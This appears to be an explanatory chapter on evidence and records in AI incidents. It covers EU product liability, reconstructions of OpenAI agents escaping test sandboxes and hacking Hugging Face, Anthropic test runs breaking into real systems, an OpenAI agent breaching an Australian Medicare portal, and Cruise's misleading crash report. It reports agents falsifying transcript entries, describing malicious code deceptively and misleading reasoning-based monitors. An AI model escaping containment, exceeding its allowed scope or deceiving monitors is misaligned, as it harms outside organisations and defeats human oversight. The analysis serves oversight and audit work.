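Someone injured by a faulty AI product usually has no access to its logs. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, puts a manufacturer that withholds them at a legal disadvantage. It treats software as a product and requires member states to put its rules into national law. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

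The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from the original 9 December.

Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Articles 9 and 10 help them with the evidence:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
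2. At the claimant's request, the court requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form.
3. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. The defendant may try to rebut the presumption.

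Suppose an AI-controlled wheelchair drives into a wall and breaks its user's arm, and the manufacturer refuses to hand over the log of the minute before the crash. The court would presume that the wheelchair was defective. The user would still have to prove the injury and that the defect caused it, although the court must also presume causation if the damage is typical of an established defect.

The directive does not require a finding of intent, unlike the US rule on adverse inferences from lost electronic evidence, so even a disorganised manufacturer can face the presumption. A defendant in Tesla's position in *Benavides* could not avoid it just by showing that its search had been clumsy. It could argue that it had eventually disclosed the data, and the directive does not specify when disclosure comes too late to avoid the presumption.

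However, the presumption has a gap. A defendant only has to disclose evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which excludes a log that never existed and probably one that the company lawfully deleted after six months. Claimants have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to hold liable. A manufacturer that keeps its logs only for the AI Act's minimum period could therefore delete them long before a claimant sues.

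Two other presumptions may fill part of the gap. The court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage the claimant suffered. A claimant could argue that Article 12 is such a requirement, since one purpose of the log is to identify risks. The manufacturer would reply that a log would not have stopped the wheelchair. The claimant's argument is untested, and it is stronger when the missing log would have recorded earlier crashes.

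The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, for example because the technology is complex. This applies even if the manufacturer has disclosed everything it has. A manufacturer with no log may have little evidence to rebut the presumption, so it has a reason to record more than the minimum and to keep those records for at least three years.

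The directive would be much less help to the man police arrested after a false match. It compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for an arrest alone, so he would need something like a medically recognised psychological injury. It makes manufacturers, importers and other suppliers liable, not the police force that used the system. If the force kept the log on its own servers, the manufacturer might truthfully say that it had no record of who verified the match.

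## Reconstructing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face from its records

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, traced a cyberattack to its source by comparing their separate records. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well AI agents can break into software. It had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and ran the agents in environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from each other. Many agents had exercises with no workable solution. Agents escaped their environments, left each other messages on an internal OpenAI server, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility on July 21.

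### The records and their writers

Three sets of records cover the attack.

| Record | Writer | Who controls it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's logs | Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | What the intruder did inside Hugging Face |
| Transcripts | OpenAI's software | OpenAI | What each agent did, and the reasoning it wrote out as it worked |
| Message board | The agents | OpenAI, whose server held it | What the agents told each other |

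The transcripts are a useful check on the board for establishing what an agent did. Only Hugging Face's logs are outside OpenAI's control, which matters when assessing how the company behaved.

Hugging Face published its account first, on July 29. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that Hugging Face's account included lines of code and evidence from the company's systems, whereas the report OpenAI published four weeks later was almost all text with a timeline at the end. Readers can therefore check some of Hugging Face's account but must take most of OpenAI's on trust.

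Any agent could post to the message board under any name, so the name on a message was not proof of who wrote it. On July 13 one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing messages with cryptographic keys, and at least 19 posted public keys. Agents signed only 429 of the roughly 63,000 non-file messages on the board, and at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The transcripts were better evidence of authorship because they record agents posting. Investigators traced messages back to the transcripts and found that a name usually belonged to a single agent.

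### How the two companies' records matched

OpenAI did not at first connect the attack with its own tests. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its staff contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network, which staff linked to an ExploitGym test.

The next day, staff examined files that agents had stored in an account at another company. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, which let a user into an account. When OpenAI told Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion into its systems. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

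This is the strongest evidence that OpenAI's agents were the attackers. Credentials are long strings of random characters, so two companies are very unlikely to find the same ones in unrelated investigations. The server name and the storage account make coincidence even less plausible. The published account of this exchange comes from OpenAI, but Hugging Face could easily contradict it, and OpenAI had little to gain from inventing evidence against itself.

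The match was the same kind of reconciliation that would have exposed Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, but it happened after the damage was done. Hugging Face's records contained the name of an OpenAI server, though it isn't clear whether anyone at the company had recognised it before OpenAI called.

The two sets of records also match on the end of the attack. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruders on July 13, and on that day agents wrote in their transcripts that their stolen credentials had stopped working.

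### The outside investigation

OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its agents had behaved. METR is a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, and Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, took part under a contract with METR.

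The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine researchers there. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could only ask for data. They also could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too.

Their evidence was a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The copy contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to fit the board's format. Together, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

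The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run but not for each action. The investigators estimated the rest from moments when an agent happened to look up the time, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them. The estimates were usually close, enough to show that agents began joining the attack on the morning of July 11, but not which of two agents acted first when they acted a minute or two apart.

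### How complete the transcripts were

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Someone who read only these might have thought they covered the whole attack, because they came from a search for it.

The investigators tested this on their second visit by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they could find the agent responsible for only three of these. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack.

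That figure would have undermined most conclusions about what the agents did not do. If only one agent had done something important, the investigators would have had about a 70% chance of never seeing it.

OpenAI then ran a simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that mentioned the board's address, which added most of the final 1,300. When the investigators sampled another 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93, identified the likely writer of six more, and could not trace the last one. They concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. They estimated that the dataset captured only a bit over 90% of that activity, because technical resets had erased parts of some transcripts and others ended too early.

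The sample supports these estimates fairly well. If 5% of messages had come from agents missing from the dataset, a random sample of 100 would include at most one such message only about 4% of the time. The exact-match rate is less certain, since 93 matches in a sample that size are compatible with a true rate between about 86% and 97%. The investigators separately used the resets to estimate a loss of 3% to 4%.

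However, the test could miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, because OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by looking for the board and the investigators checked them against messages on it. The 285 earlier transcripts might include some such agents, since staff had searched for signs of the intrusion itself. Both of the investigators' main sources came from OpenAI. A better check would start from Hugging Face's logs and look for a transcript of each of the intruder's actions.

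The agents also communicated in other places, including smaller boards and outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the messages that passed through the server it was on. The investigators thought this was plausible but did not check it carefully.

### What the investigators saw and what OpenAI attested

For some questions the team could examine evidence, and for others it had only a statement from OpenAI.

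| Question | What the investigators saw | What OpenAI told them |
|---|---|---|
| Had anyone removed parts of the transcripts? | No sign of it | The transcripts were unredacted |
| What happened to messages from before July 6? | No board messages from June 26 to July 6 | A change of server had erased them |
| Did anything critical happen between June 26 and July 6? | One transcript, from an agent that gained control of the server on June 26 | They were missing no critical steps |
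| Was the June 26 takeover of the server the first? | Outside their scope | Yes |

Some indirect evidence supports the statement that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators matched 93 of 100 random messages to the actions that posted them. If large passages about the board had been cut, many messages would have had no matching action. OpenAI controlled both records and could in theory have altered both, but doing so consistently across 1.2 million entries and such long transcripts in a few weeks would have been extremely hard. The matching is weaker evidence about passages unrelated to the board.

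Transcripts could be wrong because of what agents did as well as what the company redacted. About 7% of them contained entries that agents had falsified, and the investigators could not rule out that some agents had also succeeded in editing their records afterwards. Storing checkpoints with an outside party during the test, as described earlier, would have exposed later edits but not entries that were false from the start.

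The message board has a similar weakness. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers it ran on, and OpenAI did not copy it until July 20. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and thought it unlikely that any had materially changed what was copied. But they had no transcripts from after July 13, when deleting messages would have been easier.

The statements about the period before July 6 are harder to assess. On July 4, heavy use by agents crashed the server, and security staff found that agents had taken control of it. The investigators wrote that OpenAI switched to a fresh server on July 6 and attested that this had erased every message on the board. But in its own report, OpenAI wrote that it took the compromised server offline on July 5 and "preserved its storage".

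Both statements could be true. The new server would have started empty, so the messages would have disappeared from the system in use while a copy survived on the old server's disks. Alternatively, OpenAI may have preserved only part of the storage and discarded the part that held the messages. Anyone who wants to know what the agents wrote that week should ask for the preserved storage before accepting that the messages are gone. In the Tesla case, staff did not find the crash data where they looked, but it was still on the company's servers.

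The answer also affects OpenAI's other attestation, that no critical step was missing. If the messages no longer exist, OpenAI must have based this on something else, perhaps transcripts. If they do exist, the investigators could have read them. The investigators' report doesn't explain how OpenAI knew.

Much also depends on what counts as critical. OpenAI's report describes agents using the board from June 26 to July 4 to share credentials, commands and results. OpenAI treats the attack as a separate chain of events because the agents used a different flaw to reach the internet in July. But it also wrote that the agents that set up the July board had been trained while an earlier board existed. Someone asking how the agents learned to cooperate might well call the period from June 26 to July 4 critical, but the causes of the behaviour were outside the investigators' scope.

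### Analysis by AI agents

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they handed most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and spent about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided. The analysis agents searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, picked out passages for the investigators to read and wrote summaries, producing well over a thousand pages.

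Wijk and colleagues called these agents "often-unreliable" and gave examples. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, running about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators found no case of the model lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed one.

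This matters most when a search finds nothing. The investigators looked for agents that had tried to warn a human about the hacking, and found between three and six that had considered it but none that had done it. If, for illustration, the transcripts contain 90% of what the agents did and the analysis agents recognise 80% of attempts to warn someone, the search would have a 72% chance of finding a single attempt. If ten agents had tried, it would almost certainly have found at least one, as long as the analysis agents' mistakes were independent. But the same model did all the searching, so if it tended to overlook a particular kind of warning, it could have missed all ten.

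A second search with another company's model would have been an easy way to test how much the results depended on which model was used.

### Sorting the findings

The verdicts below are supported, contradicted and undecidable, as in the email example, although these claims are less precise than Zhao's method requires.

| Claim | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Supported | Matching credentials, server name and storage account in both companies' investigations |
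| Hundreds of agents took part together | Supported | Board messages traced to transcripts |
| OpenAI's test environment isolated the agents | Contradicted | The message board and the attack |
| The agents attacked mainly to get the test answers | Contradicted | They could already produce the answers |
| Only two models took part | Undecidable | Agents outside the dataset |
| No agent tried to warn a human | Undecidable | Gaps in the transcripts and unreliable searches |
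| Nothing critical happened between June 26 and July 6 | Undecidable | OpenAI's word and one transcript |
| Someone at OpenAI stopped the main attackers on July 12 | Undecidable | Many agents ended at once, for unknown reasons |

Most of the undecidable claims are that something did not happen, which, as Zhao's proof showed, incomplete records can't support.

Even the supported claims are less certain in their details than in their broad outline. The investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. The second figure came from the AI agents' classification of transcripts, and some of the 700 may have taken part only briefly, but an error of 50 either way would not change anything important.

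Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, but the investigators found a different motive. The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of finding each other, two days before the attack. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and they hoped to learn at Hugging Face how the scorer worked.

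The analysis agents also classified the motives of 100 agents that had joined in the busiest hour. They judged that about 60% mainly sought information about the scorer, while about 30% mainly sought solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, so the better evidence of motive is that the answers were already available. The reasoning an agent writes before acting may also not fully explain why it acted.

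At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators thought something outside the agents had ended the runs but did not know what, which is the most interesting gap for anyone studying oversight.

A crash or a routine limit on test length probably stopped the agents. It is less likely that a person at OpenAI noticed the attack and shut them down, since OpenAI's own account dates the first suspicion to July 19. If someone did, it would have been the most important safety act of that week. OpenAI's system logs for that minute should show what stopped the agents and, if it was a person, whose account gave the command.

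The two published reports also disagree on a smaller point. The investigators wrote that on July 10 an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the board. OpenAI wrote that an agent found and published 14 that day. The investigators and OpenAI may have counted different things, such as credentials found and credentials tested. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so neither side had a chance to reconcile the numbers. Hugging Face knows which accounts the intruders used and could probably resolve this quickly.

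### Who controlled the scope and the redactions

OpenAI set the dates for the outside investigation, June 26 to July 13, and almost everything the investigators read came from the last week of that period. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one, added at OpenAI's request, about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had handled the incident, whether the agents had done similar things elsewhere, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

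OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version included more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to 30, citing intellectual property. It also removed some numbers and some information about how the internal model was trained and used.

Critics argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because the company it examined chose the period it covered, the questions it asked and what readers could see. They added that investigators who hope to be invited to investigate the next incident have a reason to go easy on the company.

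Wijk and colleagues largely conceded the point about incentives. They wrote in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to study serious incidents, and that this had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. But they also wrote that "we stand by our substantive claims and conclusions". They took no payment from OpenAI apart from the credits for their analysis.

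The investigators had also negotiated some protection for readers. Their report opens by stating that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions except those noted in the text. They could not honestly have published that statement if OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them mention it. The statement is also an attestation, but it comes from investigators who had seen the redacted text, not from the company. It can't cover evidence that OpenAI never gave them.

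The team's experience with the transcripts is some evidence against a cover-up. On August 3 the team asked for broader data, and OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying it would take substantial additional time to assemble. But OpenAI itself confirmed, with a larger sample, that its first selection covered only about 30% of the activity, and it then invited the team back and supplied far more data. A company trying to hide what its agents had done would probably not have helped measure how much was missing.

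OpenAI had good reason to dislike the finding that about 700 of its agents attacked another company, so its influence over the report's text makes that finding more credible, if anything. That influence is a much greater concern for reassuring statements, such as the one about the period before July 6, and for subjects the report does not cover.

In a July update, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was also working with outside advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of what the models had done on its own network and Hugging Face's. That work covers part of what METR and Redwood Research left out. But OpenAI's later report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist its lawyers, and companies can often keep such work confidential. If CrowdStrike's findings stay private, the public will have only OpenAI's summary of them.

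The records also lack the wording of the instructions OpenAI gave its agents. The investigators reported that the instructions told each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's report omits the wording, and the company did not respond when she asked about it. With the wording, outsiders could judge how clearly OpenAI had ruled out what its agents went on to do.

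### Senator Hawley's request for records

On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Sam Altman that a Senate subcommittee was investigating the incident. Reuters reported that he accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" and called its decision to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour "reckless". He asked for answers to 16 questions and records of OpenAI's policies, procedures and handling of such behaviour by October 1. OpenAI had not commented when Reuters reported on the letter, three weeks before the deadline.

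Hawley's accusation of recklessness concerns decisions that people made. Little evidence about those decisions has been published, but OpenAI's report discloses several. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an internal server as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken over the server. OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about, and the tests resumed on July 7, the day before agents set up the board they used for the attack.

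According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI "gave approval to restart experiments" that day. They don't name the approver, and OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their scope. Restarting the tests mattered for safety, and to judge the decision an outsider would need to know who had the authority to approve it, what OpenAI's rules required first, and what the approver had been told. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not then know about the message board or understand its significance. So the approval may have met every condition in OpenAI's rules and still have come from someone who didn't know the most important fact, which the on-call team had established ten days earlier.

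The subcommittee can't answer these questions from the 1,300 transcripts, because they record the agents and not their supervisors. The useful records would be the on-call team's notes from June 27, the incident file from July 5 and whatever the approver signed or wrote on July 7. If nobody made a formal record of the approval, the subcommittee would have to rely on messages and the memories of the people involved.

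## Transcripts kept but read late: Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

Investigators used OpenAI's transcripts to study the Hugging Face attack in detail a month later, but the company's staff did not suspect anything until six days after it ended. Logs help people supervise an AI agent only if a person or a program reads them in time to act. The attack led OpenAI and Anthropic to search old transcripts, and both found break-ins that nobody had noticed.

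### What Anthropic found in its old tests

Anthropic measures the hacking ability of its Claude models with capture-the-flag exercises. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching past tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, because four of them were attempts at the same exercise and hit the same company.

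All six took place in environments run by Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for Anthropic. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

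The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Once Anthropic started looking, it identified all three within a day. The two organisations it could reach by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions either.

Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone who read the transcript a few hours in could have stopped the rest of the run. The malicious package was online for only about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, so only an automatic check could have caught it in time. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added that the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

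### What the first search missed

Anthropic had relied on AI agents for the July search. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, found a set that the search had missed. These runs also had internet access, and one contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems.

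The search had covered only runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents happened because the company was wrong about which environments were cut off from the internet, so a search based on the same beliefs was likely to miss some runs.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to hacking and many training runs. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for closer reading. According to Anthropic (2026), the search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

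Closer reading also changed Anthropic's account of the incidents it had already found. In July it wrote that the models had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation, a conclusion that relied heavily on the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from points in the transcript, with clearer evidence that the environment was real. The model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

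The September account also says that Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July post does not mention. Anthropic may have told the company privately, but readers of the July post would have underestimated the damage.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal had already refused some of its requests. The agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server.

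Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after a review covering billions of runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

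The table compares this case with the earliest of Anthropic's July incidents and with the one it found later. Anthropic gave only the month for some events, so those delays are shown as ranges. The OpenAI dates are in Australian time, so the breach is dated June 19, though it was still June 18 in the United States.

| | Anthropic, earliest July case | Anthropic, fourth case | OpenAI, Medicare portal |
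|---|---|---|---|
| Event | April | January | June 19 |
| Record | During the run | During the run | During the run |
| Discovery | July 24 | August | By August 12 |
| Notice to those affected | July 27 | By September 9 | September 10 |
| Publication | July 30 | September 9 | September 24 |
| **Event to discovery** | 85 to 114 days | 182 to 242 days | At most 54 days |
| **Discovery to notice** | 3 days | At most 39 days | At least 29 days |
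| **Notice to publication** | 3 days | Not known | 14 days |
| **Event to publication** | 91 to 120 days | 221 to 251 days | 97 days |

Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to discover its July cases but quicker to tell others what it had found. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He added that the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information.

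Quick notice is the better policy, because an organisation can close a security hole before anyone understands the whole incident. Services Australia took the portal offline on September 15, five days after the email and while it was still investigating. By then OpenAI had known about the break-in for at least 34 days. Because Anthropic gave notice quickly, its first account missed an incident and included a claim it later withdrew, but the affected organisations had about six more weeks to make repairs than if it had waited for the fuller account.

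Sending a notice doesn't mean anyone has read it. OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, which the agency's staff checked daily, and the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach on September 19.

Services Australia also had logs, which are an independent record of what the agent did. After the email, its staff went through them to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI said. Both organisations had therefore held evidence of the break-in for weeks, and OpenAI was the first to look at its own. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had failed to detect the breach.

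### What "no incidents found" means

At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, described a search of hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites. "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked," he said, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the search was to find an incident if one had occurred.

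If a company reads a random 5% of its runs and recognises 80% of the incidents in them, its chance of catching any one incident is 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. If exactly one incident happened, the company will find nothing 96% of the time. If *n* incidents happened independently, the chance of finding none is 0.96ⁿ.

| Incidents that happened | Chance that the search finds none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 10 | 66% |
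| 17 | 50% |
| 50 | 13% |
| 74 | 5% |

A company with 17 incidents would therefore have an even chance of truthfully reporting that it had found none. Finding none is decent evidence against 74 incidents but almost no evidence against two or three. If the search finds one, there were probably many more, since it catches only one in 25 on average.

The earlier formula for missing records applies here, with the chance of catching an incident in place of the recording rate. An auditor who thought it 30% likely that one incident had happened should still think it 29% likely after this clean search. If the company had read every run and recognised 80% of incidents, the figure would fall to 8%. Recognising every incident while reading only 5% of runs would barely help, because the chance of catching one would rise only from 4% to 5%.

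Anthropic has not said what share of transcripts it previously sampled. If it had read 5% of the 141,006 runs with the same 80% accuracy, it would have had about a 22% chance of catching at least one of the six that went wrong. Catching one would probably have been enough to prompt a search of the rest. This calculation treats the six as independent, but four were runs of the same exercise, and a reader who misunderstood one of those might well have misunderstood all four.

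The search of 481 million transcripts was far more thorough than this example, but it is hard to say how likely it was to catch an incident. Claude never read the 98% of transcripts that the first scan filtered out, so the search would have missed any incident without the signs that the scan looked for. It found all four known incidents, but Anthropic knew about them before running the search, and a search that catches only half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. A better test would be to plant invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds, as Zhao suggests for audits of agents' logs.

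The result, "no other cases of similar or worse severity", is consistent with any number of milder ones. Mother Jones, citing an Axios report based on unnamed sources, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. Most of the results were not public, and the sources knew of no tangible harm from the incidents.

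OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records. According to ITPro, the portal did not hold individual patients' data, which supports OpenAI's statement better than a search alone could.

### Reading transcripts sooner

Both companies now check some transcripts while the agent is still working. Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its offline monitoring, which happens later, to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. Some outside firms test unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic asked them to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed and to monitor each run continuously.

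Anthropic tested its new monitors on the July incidents. Those that block actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a set of offline monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic had accepted much the same explanation in its own first account. A monitor that saw only the model's actions and network traffic would probably be less prone to this error.

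When Anthropic reviewed its training environments, it found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct automated flags as false alarms and left flawed environments in use longer than they should have.

Before the summer, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its most advanced models and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, according to its August post. The Medicare run was an evaluation, so it was outside that focus. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. He said this let the company alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, though it is unclear from KBC's report whether the 48 hours ran from the hack or from its discovery.

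Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, reported OpenAI's estimate that the expanded monitoring, which reads transcripts sooner, adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models it covers. Reading them late is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of old data, and it had notified more than 100 organisations.

Outsiders have checked parts of these findings. Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its portal with its own testers and compared OpenAI's account with its logs. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence agency, also worked on the case. These checks covered one break-in well, but they can't show how many others OpenAI's search missed. The Australian government has since accepted a review's recommendations for mandatory reporting and independent evaluation of models, according to Computertrends'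 *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

Irregular worked with Anthropic on the July search, but it was not a neutral checker because it had run the faulty environments. In a September 2 letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. Without the logs, he wrote, no outsider could evaluate Anthropic's claim that its usual safeguards would have prevented the incidents.

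A week later, Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript and announced an agreement for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks. METR would have access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The announcement included no findings. The network logs that Casar asked about would be the best starting point, if they exist. With them, METR could list every connection from a test environment to the outside world and check whether Anthropic's search had covered the transcript of the run that made it. The January incident should have shown up in such a comparison, even though Anthropic believed the environment was sealed.

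## Incident reports as evidence: Cruise and the laws for frontier AI developers

OpenAI waited at least 29 days after discovering the Medicare break-in before it told the affected Australian agency. Reporting laws set deadlines to prevent such delays, but a company can meet every deadline and still mislead the officials who read its report. Cruise, which ran driverless cars in San Francisco, did this in October 2023.

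### A punctual report that left out the dragging

On October 2, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but ran her over before stopping. Its software did not detect her underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, its September 2024 settlement with Cruise, sets out the rules in force at the time of the crash. Cruise had to report the crash within one calendar day of learning about it, report again on the tenth day, and file an update if it later received important new information. The form asked for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

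| Date | What Cruise gave NHTSA | Was the dragging included? |
|---|---|---|
| October 3, morning | A spoken summary on a video call | No |
| October 3, same call | A video of the crash | Yes, but that part did not play |
| October 3, before the written report | A copy of the video | Yes |
| October 3, afternoon | The one-day report | No |
| October 11 | The ten-day report | No |
| November 3 | An updated report | Yes |

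NHTSA objected to the contents of the first two reports but not to their timing. Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and accepted at least two years of extra reporting and meetings.

In a separate criminal case, federal prosecutors charged Cruise in November 2024 with providing a false record intended to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise admitted the offence and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors can still take the charge to court if the company breaks the terms.

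Neither penalty was for hitting or dragging the pedestrian. NHTSA's settlement expressly left its investigation of the driving software open, and the other driver had caused the first impact. If Cruise had added one sentence on October 3 about the dragging, it would probably have avoided both penalties.

The criminal charge was for making the report, which was also evidence for the charge. A prosecutor would show it to a jury to prove that Cruise had made the statement, and would argue that the statement was false. The hearsay rule wouldn't exclude the report, because the rule covers only statements that a party offers as true.

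Cruise's written reports matter even though NHTSA had the video. The order required a written account as well, and officials may read that account first and rely on it when deciding which recordings to study. A defender of Cruise could argue that NHTSA had everything it needed on the first day, and that a company that wants to hide something doesn't normally send the regulator a recording of it. But Cruise also left the dragging out of its second report, eight days after it had handed over the video.

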